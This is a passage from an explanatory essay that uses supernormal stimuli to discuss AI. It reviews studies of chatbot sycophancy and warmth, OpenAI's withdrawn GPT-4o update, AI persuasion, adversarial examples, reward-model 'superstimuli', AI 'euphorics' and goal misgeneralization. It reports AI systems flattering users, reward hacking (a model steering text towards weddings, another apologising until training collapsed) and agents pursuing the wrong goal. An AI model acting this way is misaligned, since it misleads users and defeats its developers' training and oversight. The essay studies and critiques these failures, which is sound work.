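A penalty also requires somebody to specify the fault in advance, and sycophancy is difficult to specify. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 experts for *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* and found that nearly all considered it a significant problem but disagreed about which behaviours counted. Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on a test of whether systems give in to factual objections, but as the least sycophantic on a test of validation and indirectness in personal advice.

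A developer can reduce one kind of sycophancy and leave another in place. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported changes to make the model less sycophantic, but the model remained substantially sycophantic on the personal-advice test. Training a model to have other qualities that people like can also increase sycophancy. Ye and colleagues cite a finding that models trained to be warm and empathetic became much more sycophantic.

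Approval can rise without quality falling, even under competition. In El and Zou's social media task, Llama won more readers after training, and its disinformation rate fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Its starting rate was by far the highest of the six cases, so it may have had the most to gain from sticking to the article.

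## How people respond to approval-seeking systems: trials and deployed products

Training can make a chatbot flatter its users. Researchers have begun to run trials on whether the flattery harms people and whether they prefer it to what other people offer them. Products with hundreds of millions of users provide some rougher evidence.

### Agreement and apology

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how much agreement chatbots supply. They gave 11 models requests for advice and counted how often an answer that took a side endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On general questions, people endorsed the action 39% of the time and the models did so about 48 percentage points more often. (The paper's summary says "49% more often", which also seems to mean percentage points.)

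The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They chose only posts in which the forum had decided against the writer, so the human figure for comparison is 0%. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of the harmful acts that users described, such as pasting a supervisor's signature onto some work.

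Three experiments with 2,405 Americans tested the effect of this agreement. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table shows how much an endorsing reply changed their answers on a seven-point scale.

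| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral style | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as AI or human | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to return for similar advice. When they wrote to the other person in the dilemma, 50% of those who had read an endorsing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one.

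People preferred the advice that made them less willing to repair a relationship, so a company that selected models by ratings or return visits would favour that advice. But the experiments compared approval with disapproval, not ordinary approval with exaggerated approval. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. A preference for approval over disapproval is unsurprising and doesn't show that people want more approval than a friend would give.

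The harm is also uncertain. The experiments measured intentions right after the reply, not whether any friendships ended. The live chats had no forum verdict on who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to think they owed no apology.

### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user, in steps, as the gull experiments had varied a cue. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, that made the model seek a relationship when they added it to those lists. The model joked, expressed feelings, claimed experiences of its own and showed interest in the user's life. Subtracting the vector made it cold and formal.

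The researchers used a multiplier, λ, to vary how relationship-seeking the model was, creating five versions from −1 (coldest) through 0 (the unaltered model) to +1 (warmest). In a check with 297 people, perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with λ while the text stayed coherent. Then 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

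| Measure | From coldest to warmest version | Effect of time |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging and likeable the model was | Rose to a peak at 0.5, then fell | Warm versions' lead in engagingness shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | No overall difference between warm and cold | Stable |
| Sadness when conversations ended | Peaked at 0.5 | Rose, mostly in the last week |
| Feeling understood | Higher with warm versions | Fell |
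| Wanting AI companionship in future | Peaked at 0.5 | No effect from a single conversation |
| Choosing to say goodbye at the end | Highest at 0.5, but also raised at the coldest setting | Twice as common after a month as after one conversation |
| Belief that AI is really conscious | Rose steadily | No effect from a single conversation |
| Emotional and social health | No detectable difference between warm and cold | Measured before and after the month |

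People liked the warmest version less than the moderately warm one, and grew less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, and suggest that people are put off when a machine displays strong emotion or claims to have lived a life. The gull chicks' response to rods of different thickness followed a similar curve, rising and then falling.

By the researchers' measure, the median model released in 2025 had a λ of about 0.28, and models had been getting warmer each year. Developers who follow users' ratings therefore have some reason to make their models warmer, but on these results only up to a λ of around 0.5.

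The trial had no human partners, so it can't show whether the peak lies above or below the warmth of an ordinary friend.

The trial gives better evidence of a different problem, in which people like something less while wanting it more. Over the weeks, participants found the warm versions less engaging but became sadder when conversations ended. About 23% of all participants showed this pattern individually. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm version instead of a cold one, one more will develop it. The estimate rises to one in 11 when people also discuss emotional matters instead of politics.

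Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and being sad at an ending isn't a disorder. But the sadness didn't come with any lasting measured benefit. Straight after a conversation, warm versions lifted people's mood by 2.5 points out of 100 more than cold ones did, but this advantage also faded. After a month, the difference in emotional health between warm and cold was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05. Most people probably lose time that they could have spent on something better.

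### Companions outside the trial

One third of the participants in the four-week trial had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year, 8% of them weekly and 4% daily. Most had used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, and only about 5% had used products designed for companionship. A trial of a general-purpose model is therefore relevant to how people usually use AI for companionship, although conversations scheduled by researchers differ from ones that people start when they are lonely.

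Kirk and colleagues cite earlier studies that found better mood, less loneliness and fewer suicidal thoughts among people who use AI companions, and others that found dependence and less contact with other people. These results don't necessarily conflict. A lonely person may gain more from a companion than the average adult in a national sample would, and a conversation may help for an evening but have no effect a month later.

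Other null results agree with the trial's. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite an experiment by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily followed personal advice from AI but their wellbeing did not improve.

In the four-week trial, participants who discussed personal problems also ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. They were no worse off than people who had talked to the model only once, so the conversations probably failed to help rather than causing harm. This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the one-month and single-conversation groups.

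### More arguments than a person can type

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and human experts could change people's views on British policy questions. The experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and prepared for about eight paid hours each. They moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a non-political chat. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the experts did.

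AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while human debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers made an AI system write at human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had since received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

Here the cue does exceed its natural range, people respond more strongly than they do to the best humans available, and the difference disappears when the cue is returned to the human range. The cue also isn't a reliable sign of a good case. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and how much people felt their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

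But people may not have been responding to the sheer number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues note that each claim could persuade a little by itself, or that a longer list could be more likely to contain the one argument a particular person finds convincing. Someone persuaded by a good argument hasn't fallen for an exaggerated cue. The study's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

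In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI system raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. People also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to, which is direct evidence that they preferred it to humans doing the same job. However, the fundraisers were typing to strangers, and giving to a children's charity is not obviously harmful.

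Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither the AI's nor the fundraisers' effect on giving was detectable after four and a half months.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

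The tests before release mostly looked good. OpenAI had evaluations for mathematics, coding, general usefulness and some kinds of danger, but none for sycophancy. It also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' approval.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on giving too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

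The episode resembles the overoptimization experiments in that approval rose while the company's own judgement of quality fell. It differs in how quickly people noticed. Users in the small test liked the model, but within days of the full release, OpenAI had enough feedback and other evidence to conclude that it was worse. Kirk's trial suggests that one reason short tests can mislead is that a warm model appeals most in the first conversation.

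### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users protested under #Keep4o, and the company restored the model as an option within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 of their posts in English. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or friend, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

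Lai warns that the posts came from only 381 accounts, and that people writing for an audience may exaggerate their grief. Attachment was also just part of the complaint. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which sorted a far larger set of posts, found about as many posts on OpenAI's response and users' trust in the company as on experiences with the model. Many people would object to losing a tool they had paid for, whether or not it flattered them.

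The protests also concerned a different version of GPT-4o from the one OpenAI had withdrawn in April. They are evidence that some users loved GPT-4o, but not that they loved the extreme flattery of the withdrawn version.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported a second wave of protest when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o for good. One reason OpenAI gave was that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That could still be several hundred thousand people, if ChatGPT had at least the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in April 2025. The company also said that users' comments on GPT-4o's warmth had shaped two later models. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

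Similar grief has followed changes to products designed as companions. Lai describes users of the app Soulmate who spoke of its closure as a death, and users of Replika who felt the same about the removal of erotic role-play in 2023. This distress shows that people were attached to the apps, but not that the apps were bad for them, since people also grieve for friends who did them good.

### What Twitter ranked and what users wanted

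Social media companies have used engagement signals for longer than chatbot developers. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter's ranking algorithm in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They then mixed the order of the posts and asked the user about each one, including whether the user wanted to see more like it.

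Users rated the posts Twitter's algorithm chose slightly higher overall than recent posts, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its choices of political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than recent ones. The algorithm's posts expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24), and left readers thinking worse of those opponents. Twitter had found in its own experiments that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

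So the engagement signal had stopped tracking what people said they wanted from political posts, though not from posts overall. Angry political posts may act as an exaggerated cue, but real people wrote them, and the algorithm only moved them to the top.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the same posts, about 20 per user, by what users said they wanted. This reduced anger, partisanship and hostility, but almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents remained about as common. Asking people what they want therefore introduces its own bias, in favor of their side, at least with so few posts to choose from.

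### Why company records can't settle the cause

OpenAI made several changes to its model in April 2025, including to its use of feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. To find out which caused the flattery, the company would have to retrain the model with one change removed at a time, and it did not report doing so in either of its accounts. It called its explanation an early assessment.

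The test on a small group of users was a real experiment, because the company compared two models in use. But it recorded clicks, preferences and patterns of use, so it can show that a model causes people to give more thumbs-up, but not whether it leaves them better or worse off. Records of heavy use can't establish on their own that companions make people lonely. If lonely people use companions more, loneliness and heavy use will occur together even when the companion has no effect.

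Audits such as the one of Twitter establish what an algorithm causes readers to see, but not how months of exposure affect them. The algorithm also influenced the list of recent posts, since people tend to follow accounts it has already shown them, and writers may have learned to produce what it rewards. Milli and colleagues note that other studies of ranking algorithms found no lasting change in users' beliefs.

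The accounts are more useful as evidence of what OpenAI intended. Its published principles discouraged sycophancy, and it withdrew the update despite some embarrassment. This suggests that OpenAI released a sycophantic model because users had approved of it, not because it set out to make one. But the evidence comes from OpenAI itself, and outsiders can't check it against internal records.

### Agreement from anyone

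People may enjoy agreement from anyone, in which case AI only makes an ordinary pleasure easy to get and constantly available. Lorenz's cat may then be a better model than the goose, as with candy bars.

Cheng and colleagues provide the best evidence for this reading. In their second experiment, they told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI, although an AI had written every reply. The label did not change how far an endorsing reply shifted people's judgement. Participants rated replies higher when they thought a person had written them, by 0.64 points for quality on the seven-point scale.

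The amount of agreement differs much more. A person who asked for general advice would find support about twice as often from the models as from people. The models are also available at any hour, and the person doesn't have to listen to anyone else's problems in return. In Kirk's trial, daily conversations left a detectable wish for AI companionship a month later, but single conversations did not.

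The evidence on flattery and companionship favours the cat example, but it isn't conclusive because no study has varied warmth and availability separately while also offering people who were equally available. Persuasion fits the goose example better, since the AI systems' advantage came from putting more into each conversation than a human could, and disappeared when the researchers prevented that.

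The right remedy depends on whether the problem is exaggerated warmth or a constant supply of agreement. If it is warmth, developers can make each answer plainer. If it is supply, limits on use might help more, because a plain but agreeable chatbot could still displace people who would sometimes disagree. Cheng and colleagues found that neither a neutral tone nor telling people that the advice came from an AI weakened the effect of agreement.

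### Training for longer-term benefit

After the April withdrawal, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. Anderson and colleagues go further, proposing that every provider offer a mode trained and tested for users' wellbeing over weeks or longer. Users would opt in to this mode, and could also choose whether the system should carry out requests, think a problem through with them or challenge them. The system would briefly explain why it disagreed, and the user could overrule it.

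One example is a person who keeps asking whether someone they like is losing interest. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once. Repeated for weeks, it can keep the person from facing the truth, but a rater who sees one exchange at a time won't mark it down.

Companies could correct this by asking users later how things turned out, but those reports are harder to link to particular answers than a thumbs-up, which arrives at once and refers to a single answer. If a person has 20 conversations in a month and gets ten answers in each, one wellbeing score reflects 200 answers and everything else that happened that month. The effects are also likely to be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between two models, a company would need about 6,300 people using each, without adjusting for how they felt at the start.

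Anderson and colleagues suggest some easier substitutes. Raters could mark answers for qualities that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as inviting the user to consider another person's view. Developers could also train a network to predict how a conversation will turn out from part of it. Both would be new proxies, and a system trained hard on either might learn to mention the other person's feelings in every answer without helping anyone. A system trained on survey answers might learn to make people report that they were doing well even if they weren't.

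Following people for weeks also means collecting intimate information about them, and someone has to decide what counts as doing well. Anderson and colleagues address both concerns by making the mode voluntary and asking for as little data as possible, though they accept that defaults and labels would still steer people.

A voluntary mode also has to attract users. Cheng's participants rated critical replies lower and were less inclined to return, so the people who most need disagreement may not choose it. But many people in the phone-use experiment accepted limits on their own future use when researchers offered them, which gives some reason for hope. Kirk's participants also came to like the cold versions more over the month, by about 0.19 points per session. A company that compared models after four weeks instead of one conversation would find a much smaller advantage for warmth, and it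 could make that comparison without deciding what a good life is.

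## Inputs that AI systems over-respond to

In the trials on flattery and warmth, people responded to cues that AI systems produced. Researchers can also put an AI system in the place of the gull chick. They take a trained network, hold it fixed, and search for the input that makes one of its outputs as large as possible. The output might be the score that a reward model gives an answer, or the confidence with which a classifier, a network that sorts pictures into categories, labels a picture as a starfish.

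A network is easier to study than a chick because it responds to the millionth input just as it would have to the first, whereas chicks lose interest. Researchers also don't have to guess which feature matters. They can calculate whether brightening each pixel in a picture slightly would raise the response, adjust all the pixels accordingly, and repeat. When they can't do the calculation, they can evolve the inputs, as Ponce's group did with pictures for monkey neurons.

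### Near certainty about static

Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune made this kind of search famous with *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (2015). They evolved pictures for a classifier of handwritten digits by repeatedly keeping the ones it was most confident about and altering them. Within 50 generations, they had pictures that looked like static to people but that the classifier labelled as particular digits with at least 99.99% confidence.

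One classifier sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Its median confidence was about 22% for pictures made by altering individual pixels, and about 88% for pictures made by altering a formula that draws regular shapes and colours. The pictures made with the formula looked like abstract patterns, though some contained a recognisable part of the object, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. Many repeated one element, and removing some of the copies often lowered the confidence slightly. So the classifier responded a little more strongly to extra stitching than to the amount a baseball has.

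The near certainty arises partly because a classifier has to divide 100% among its categories, which usually don't include "nothing in particular". A picture that only weakly resembles a baseball can score high as a baseball if it resembles everything else even less. When Nguyen and his co-authors retrained the photograph classifier with the evolved patterns as an extra category, its median confidence in newly evolved pictures fell to about 12%, but the same method failed for digits.

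Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that networks are vulnerable because many tiny changes can add up. Suppose a network's response is a weighted sum of a picture's brightness values, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. A colour picture 256 pixels square has 196,608 of these values. Changing one value by 0.01 changes the response by 0.0001. Changing all of them by that amount in random directions typically changes the response by about 0.04, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. But if every change raises the response, the total is about 19.7, more than 400 times as much. A search can therefore easily find pictures that nobody would come across by chance.

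In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the patterns behind such responses help classify ordinary photographs. They altered photographs slightly so that a network put each one in a different, randomly chosen category, then relabelled the photographs to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat". They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It got about 63% right, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among the ten categories.

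Ilyas and his co-authors trained a network on pictures in which the only thing that went with the label "cat" was a pattern people couldn't see. The network could then recognise real cats, so the pattern must also occur in real photographs of them. A picture that looks like noise to people may therefore contain more of a real, useful feature than any photograph does, which would make it a supernormal stimulus in the strict sense. However, the researchers tested small changes to photographs, not pictures built up from noise.

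Networks have improved enormously since then, but this weakness remains. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) shows that a subtly altered picture can make commercial systems such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 give confident answers about something that isn't there.

### Every possible one-word answer

Language models use a fixed vocabulary of *tokens*, which are words, parts of words, emoji and bits of computer code, so researchers can test every one-token answer, though they can't test every picture. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten publicly available reward models to score every token as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored either about 128,000 or about 256,000 answers.

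One model with 2 billion parameters gave its highest scores to "LOVE", "felicity" and "love". "Sonder", a word that a writer coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own, ranked slightly lower. A model with 3 billion parameters from the same developer scored "freedom" highest, followed by "LOVE" and "LIFE".

For these two models, the search found sensible answers that a person might well have chosen. It could have found a scrap of code or a string of punctuation that happened to score highly, as the search for digits found static. But a single token leaves very little room for exaggeration. It can't be longer or more effusive than a real answer, and capital letters are about the only way to make it more emphatic. Both models scored "LOVE" above "love", although the first scored "wonder" above "WONDER".

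There are too many longer answers to test them all, so Christian and colleagues used an algorithm that starts with a string of tokens and repeatedly swaps some of them for others that raise the score. With the 2-billion-parameter model and the same question, a three-token answer easily outscored every single-token answer.

| Answer | Score | Implied chance that a rater picks it over "love" |
|---|---|---|
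| "love" | 4.34 | 50% |
| "LOVE" | 4.56 | 55% |
| "LOVE" with markers for bold type on both sides | 9.05 | 99.1% |
| "LIFE." with a marker for bold type in front | 9.45 | 99.4% |

The last column assumes the model follows the usual formula for reward models, in which an answer that scores *d* points more than another beats it with probability 1/(1 + e^−d). The researchers didn't ask people to compare these answers, but it is hard to believe that 99 raters in 100 would choose "LOVE" over "love" because it was in bold capitals.

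When the researchers dropped the one-word limit and asked for the best thing ever, the search produced strings like "Ultimate answer & undervalued", followed by "authentic Love" and "Cheers friend!" Many of the winning strings were ungrammatical, and emoji were common. Answers that called the matter subjective scored well whether the question was about the best thing or the worst. Christian and colleagues call such strings linguistic "superstimuli".

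The models also disagreed with each other, although their developers had trained them for much the same purpose. In a further test, the researchers had them rank about 7,500 things, people and concepts from a website where volunteers vote between pairs. "Unconditional love" came first in five models, "Sports bra" in another, and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* in another. The rank correlations imply that two models would put a random pair in the same order about 78% of the time, and that a model would agree with the volunteers about 65% of the time. The volunteers put "Universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average. If each reward model has its own favourites, chatbots trained on different reward models should pick up different excesses.

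The reward models also tended to score frequent words higher. After controlling for how positive the words were, Christian and colleagues found this bias in five of the ten models for "greatest", two for "best" and eight for "worst". They suspect that it comes from the underlying language models, which first learned to predict common text. The bias works against exaggeration because it favours the words that were most common in training.

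### What chatbots choose

Reward models are built to give scores, but researchers can also search for inputs that a chatbot prefers. Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, describe such a search in *AI Wellbeing* (2026). They showed models pairs of conversations as if the models had taken part in them. According to Williams's *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), they then asked, "Which one of these experiences made you more happy / less sad?"

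The researchers used many such choices to calculate an average value for each experience and a spread around it. If the averages of two experiences are 1 point apart and each has a spread of 0.5, the model should choose the one with the higher average about 92% of the time. The researchers then searched for inputs with the highest possible value, which they called "euphorics". *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Ren as saying that the search optimizes only "what do you prefer, A or B".

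*AI "Euphorics" Experiments* (2026), a guide to the paper, describes an experiment in which researchers started with pictures of random noise and adjusted the pixels for 500 steps. For one model, Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, the picture's value started at about −2, passed that of the best natural picture at around step 75, and levelled off near 4.5. The finished pictures still look like noise to people, but the models described them as kittens, baby pandas, a smiling woman holding a laughing baby, or a Buddha in a garden.

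The pictures had been tuned to influence models' choices, but they also raised the models' ratings of their own happiness from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7 and made the sentiment of their replies more positive. Scores on standard tests of ability hardly changed. In another experiment, a model could repeatedly pick one of four options without knowing what each would show. One led to euphoric pictures, one to good natural pictures and the other two to unpleasant ones. Over 100 rounds, three models chose the euphoric option 61%, 78% and 82% of the time.

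This is the closest counterpart to offering an oystercatcher two eggs, because the options included a good natural picture. The claim in Gioino's article that the models showed human-like levels of addiction is too strong. Someone who picks a favourite chocolate from a box of four kinds 82% of the time isn't an addict, and in the experiment as described, the models gave up only less attractive pictures.

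The Center for AI Safety reports that "in contrived settings" models chose a euphoric text string over saving a human life. In its newsletter *New Research on AI Wellbeing*, it adds that models preferred inputs about cosy afternoons to curing cancer. It concludes that many AI preferences are "alien to human values".

The conclusion depends on how the model interpreted the question. A man might truthfully say that an afternoon in the garden would make him happier than news that a stranger had survived an operation, and still give up the afternoon to save the stranger. If the model was also judging happiness in the text comparisons, its choice of the afternoon is much less alien than it sounds. To find out whether a model would let someone die for a pleasant paragraph, researchers would have to put it in a situation where it believed its choice had that effect. The Center's other conclusion,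 that blindly maximizing AI preferences is unlikely to produce outcomes people want, doesn't need such a test. If a system gets its highest score from static, maximizing that score would produce a lot of static.

### Why the text reads well and the pictures don't

The euphoric text for one model describes sunlight through leaves, children's laughter, fresh bread, soft grass and a loved one's hand. It is easy to see why this might appeal. The searches for text and pictures worked differently, which may be enough to explain why models' tastes seem human in words but inhuman in pictures.

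In the picture search, the researchers could change every pixel by any small amount, and nothing in the procedure favoured pictures that people would recognise. Words can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, so for text the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write strings that the subject preferred. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which describes the same method in reverse, mentions a self-updating store that keeps the search escalating. The small model had learned from human text, so its strings read like human text, and the sunlight and bread in them may reflect that training as much as the subject's preferences.

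Other searches support this explanation. Christian and colleagues searched by swapping tokens, without a language model to write the strings, and most of the strings they found were not grammatical. Nguyen and colleagues got static or tidy patterns depending on how they built their pictures. Ponce's group searched through a network that generates pictures and got blurred objects instead of static. The systems differed, so none of these is a direct test. A direct test would use an image generator to search for euphoric pictures. If it found pictures of gardens and babies with values near 4.5, the static would be a product of the search. If such pictures never got close, the model would be responding to something in the static that recognisable pictures can't supply.

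The researchers also made a third kind of euphoric, called a *soft prompt*. It consists of numbers fed directly into the model in place of words, so a person can't read it.

### Fooled, or pleased?

The picture search comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network go wrong. One objection is that the static only fools the model and is not evidence about its wellbeing. The Center for AI Safety replies that the search used only forced choices, but self-reports and sentiment also shifted, so the measures seem to reflect something in common.

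The measures probably do share something, but it might only be the model's representation of what the picture shows. If the network represents the static as a smiling woman with a laughing baby, the model would prefer it to most pictures, write cheerfully about it and give a high number when asked how happy it is. A photograph of a real woman and baby should have the same effects, but weaker. Agreement between the measures that doesn't depend on content would be better evidence for a common state of wellbeing.

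Williams argues that the paper's measures don't distinguish pleasure from preferences, judgements about what is valuable, or playing the part of an assistant who enjoys some things and dislikes others, all of which a model might have or do without anything like pleasure. The measures also agree only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.47 between self-reports and choices across 42 models. *AI Welfare Is Bullshit* (Xiao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that current welfare measurements are disconnected from the truth about machine suffering.

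Williams cites some evidence of a real internal preference. Gilg and colleagues found a pattern of activity in one model that tracked which tasks it preferred, and by strengthening the pattern they could make the model choose a task it would otherwise have avoided. The method didn't work on a larger model, and removing the pattern from the first model barely changed its ordinary choices.

*AI Wellbeing* claims that current systems behave robustly as though some things are good for them and others bad, but not that they are conscious. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that such states are worth studying because they affect what systems do, whether or not they matter morally. The supernormal-stimulus model doesn't require an answer to either question. Tinbergen counted a chick's pecks without knowing whether it enjoyed pecking, and we can say that a classifier over-responds when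 it mistakes static for a digit without supposing that it likes digits. Calling the euphoric pictures adversarial examples therefore weakens the case for wellbeing, but not the case that the models over-respond.

### Running past the coin

A trained system can also follow the wrong cue when nobody has exaggerated it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully.

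During training, "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward, so the agents could not learn from the reward which one mattered. Like the bacterium in the southern hemisphere, they failed without meeting an exaggerated cue, since the right-hand end of the level was no further right than in training. Putting the coin in a random place in as few as 2% of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

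Another of their games is closer to Lorenz's example of the cat. Agents had to collect keys to open chests, and the training levels had many chests but few keys. In new levels with many keys and few chests, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for.

CoinRun agents are tiny by today's standards, and large language models are harder to test in the same way because their training data contain countless cues that occur together. The reward models that Christian and colleagues tested offer a more recent example. In the ranking of 7,500 items, the volunteers put "Black people" at about 203rd, and the models put it at about 6,591st on average. The researchers think that names of minority groups are overrepresented in the unsafe or rejected answers used in training, so the models learned to penalize the name itself. If so, an answer that mentions a group respectfully loses points for a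 name it shares with abusive answers, even though the name is an ordinary word and not an exaggerated cue.

The wellbeing experiments may have a similar confound. Ren and colleagues gave models a way to end a conversation, and the models used it more in conversations they rated as unhappy. Williams points out that a model might have learned which topics are inappropriate, which could make it both end the conversation and report feeling sad afterwards. If inappropriate topics and unhappy ones nearly always coincide, the experiment doesn't show which the model is responding to, just as a level with the coin on the right doesn't show what the agent is pursuing.

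### Compared with the gull's rod

The striped red rod and the bold, capitalised "LIFE." each beat a more realistic alternative. In both cases, much of the gain comes from an added feature, the white bands or the bold type, rather than from exaggerating the natural object. The bold type is easier to explain, since chatbots often put important words in bold and raters may have liked the answers that did.

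The picture search was more thorough than the experiments on gulls. Tinbergen and Perdeck could try only as many dummies as they had time to build, while the search adjusted nearly 200,000 values at every step. A search that thorough might find something that makes chicks peck much more than the rod does. The same rod works on herring gull chicks in general and on a related species, presumably because the chicks inherit much the same response, but according to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments*, a euphoric picture made for one AI model has little or no effect on another.

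Reward models fit the whole supernormal-stimulus model better, because their criterion is clear and anyone can check a high-scoring string by showing it to people. It is much less clear what a chatbot's preference for one experience over another was supposed to track. Without a criterion, we can say that the response to the static is stronger than to any natural picture in the comparison, but not that it fails to track what it was supposed to.

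Nobody is likely to produce a euphoric picture by accident, since random changes to pixels almost entirely cancel out. But training a language model against a reward model's score is already a search for high-scoring text, so no researcher has to look for it deliberately. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells a case from OpenAI in which Paul Christiano's team accidentally trained a language model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. Descriptions of wedding parties scored unusually well, and the language model learned to steer text towards a wedding whatever the prompt. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had inadvertently learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model kept apologising until the training run collapsed.

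Both cues, weddings and apologies, appear in ordinary writing, but the systems produced them so often that anyone who reads a few outputs in a row can easily spot the failure. Overuse of bold type or capital letters would be easier to miss, because a reader could take it for a house style.

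## The argument from superstimuli to AI goals, and its critics

A chatbot that steers every story towards a wedding does little harm, but Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the same kind of failure in a much more capable system could kill everyone. For almost twenty years, he has used superstimuli to explain why.

### From chocolate to smiling faces

Yudkowsky's March 2007 essay was about what competing firms do to their customers. His *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (November 2007) is about why customers respond as they do. It starts from a remark by John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, that organisms carry out the adaptations they have inherited instead of trying to maximize their reproductive success. Someone deliberately trying to spread his genes would never eat a cookie unless he was starving, but people eat cookies because they like the taste.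 Yudkowsky compares taste buds to a screwdriver, which won't change shape to fit a new kind of screw, because its purpose is in the designer's mind and not in the tool.

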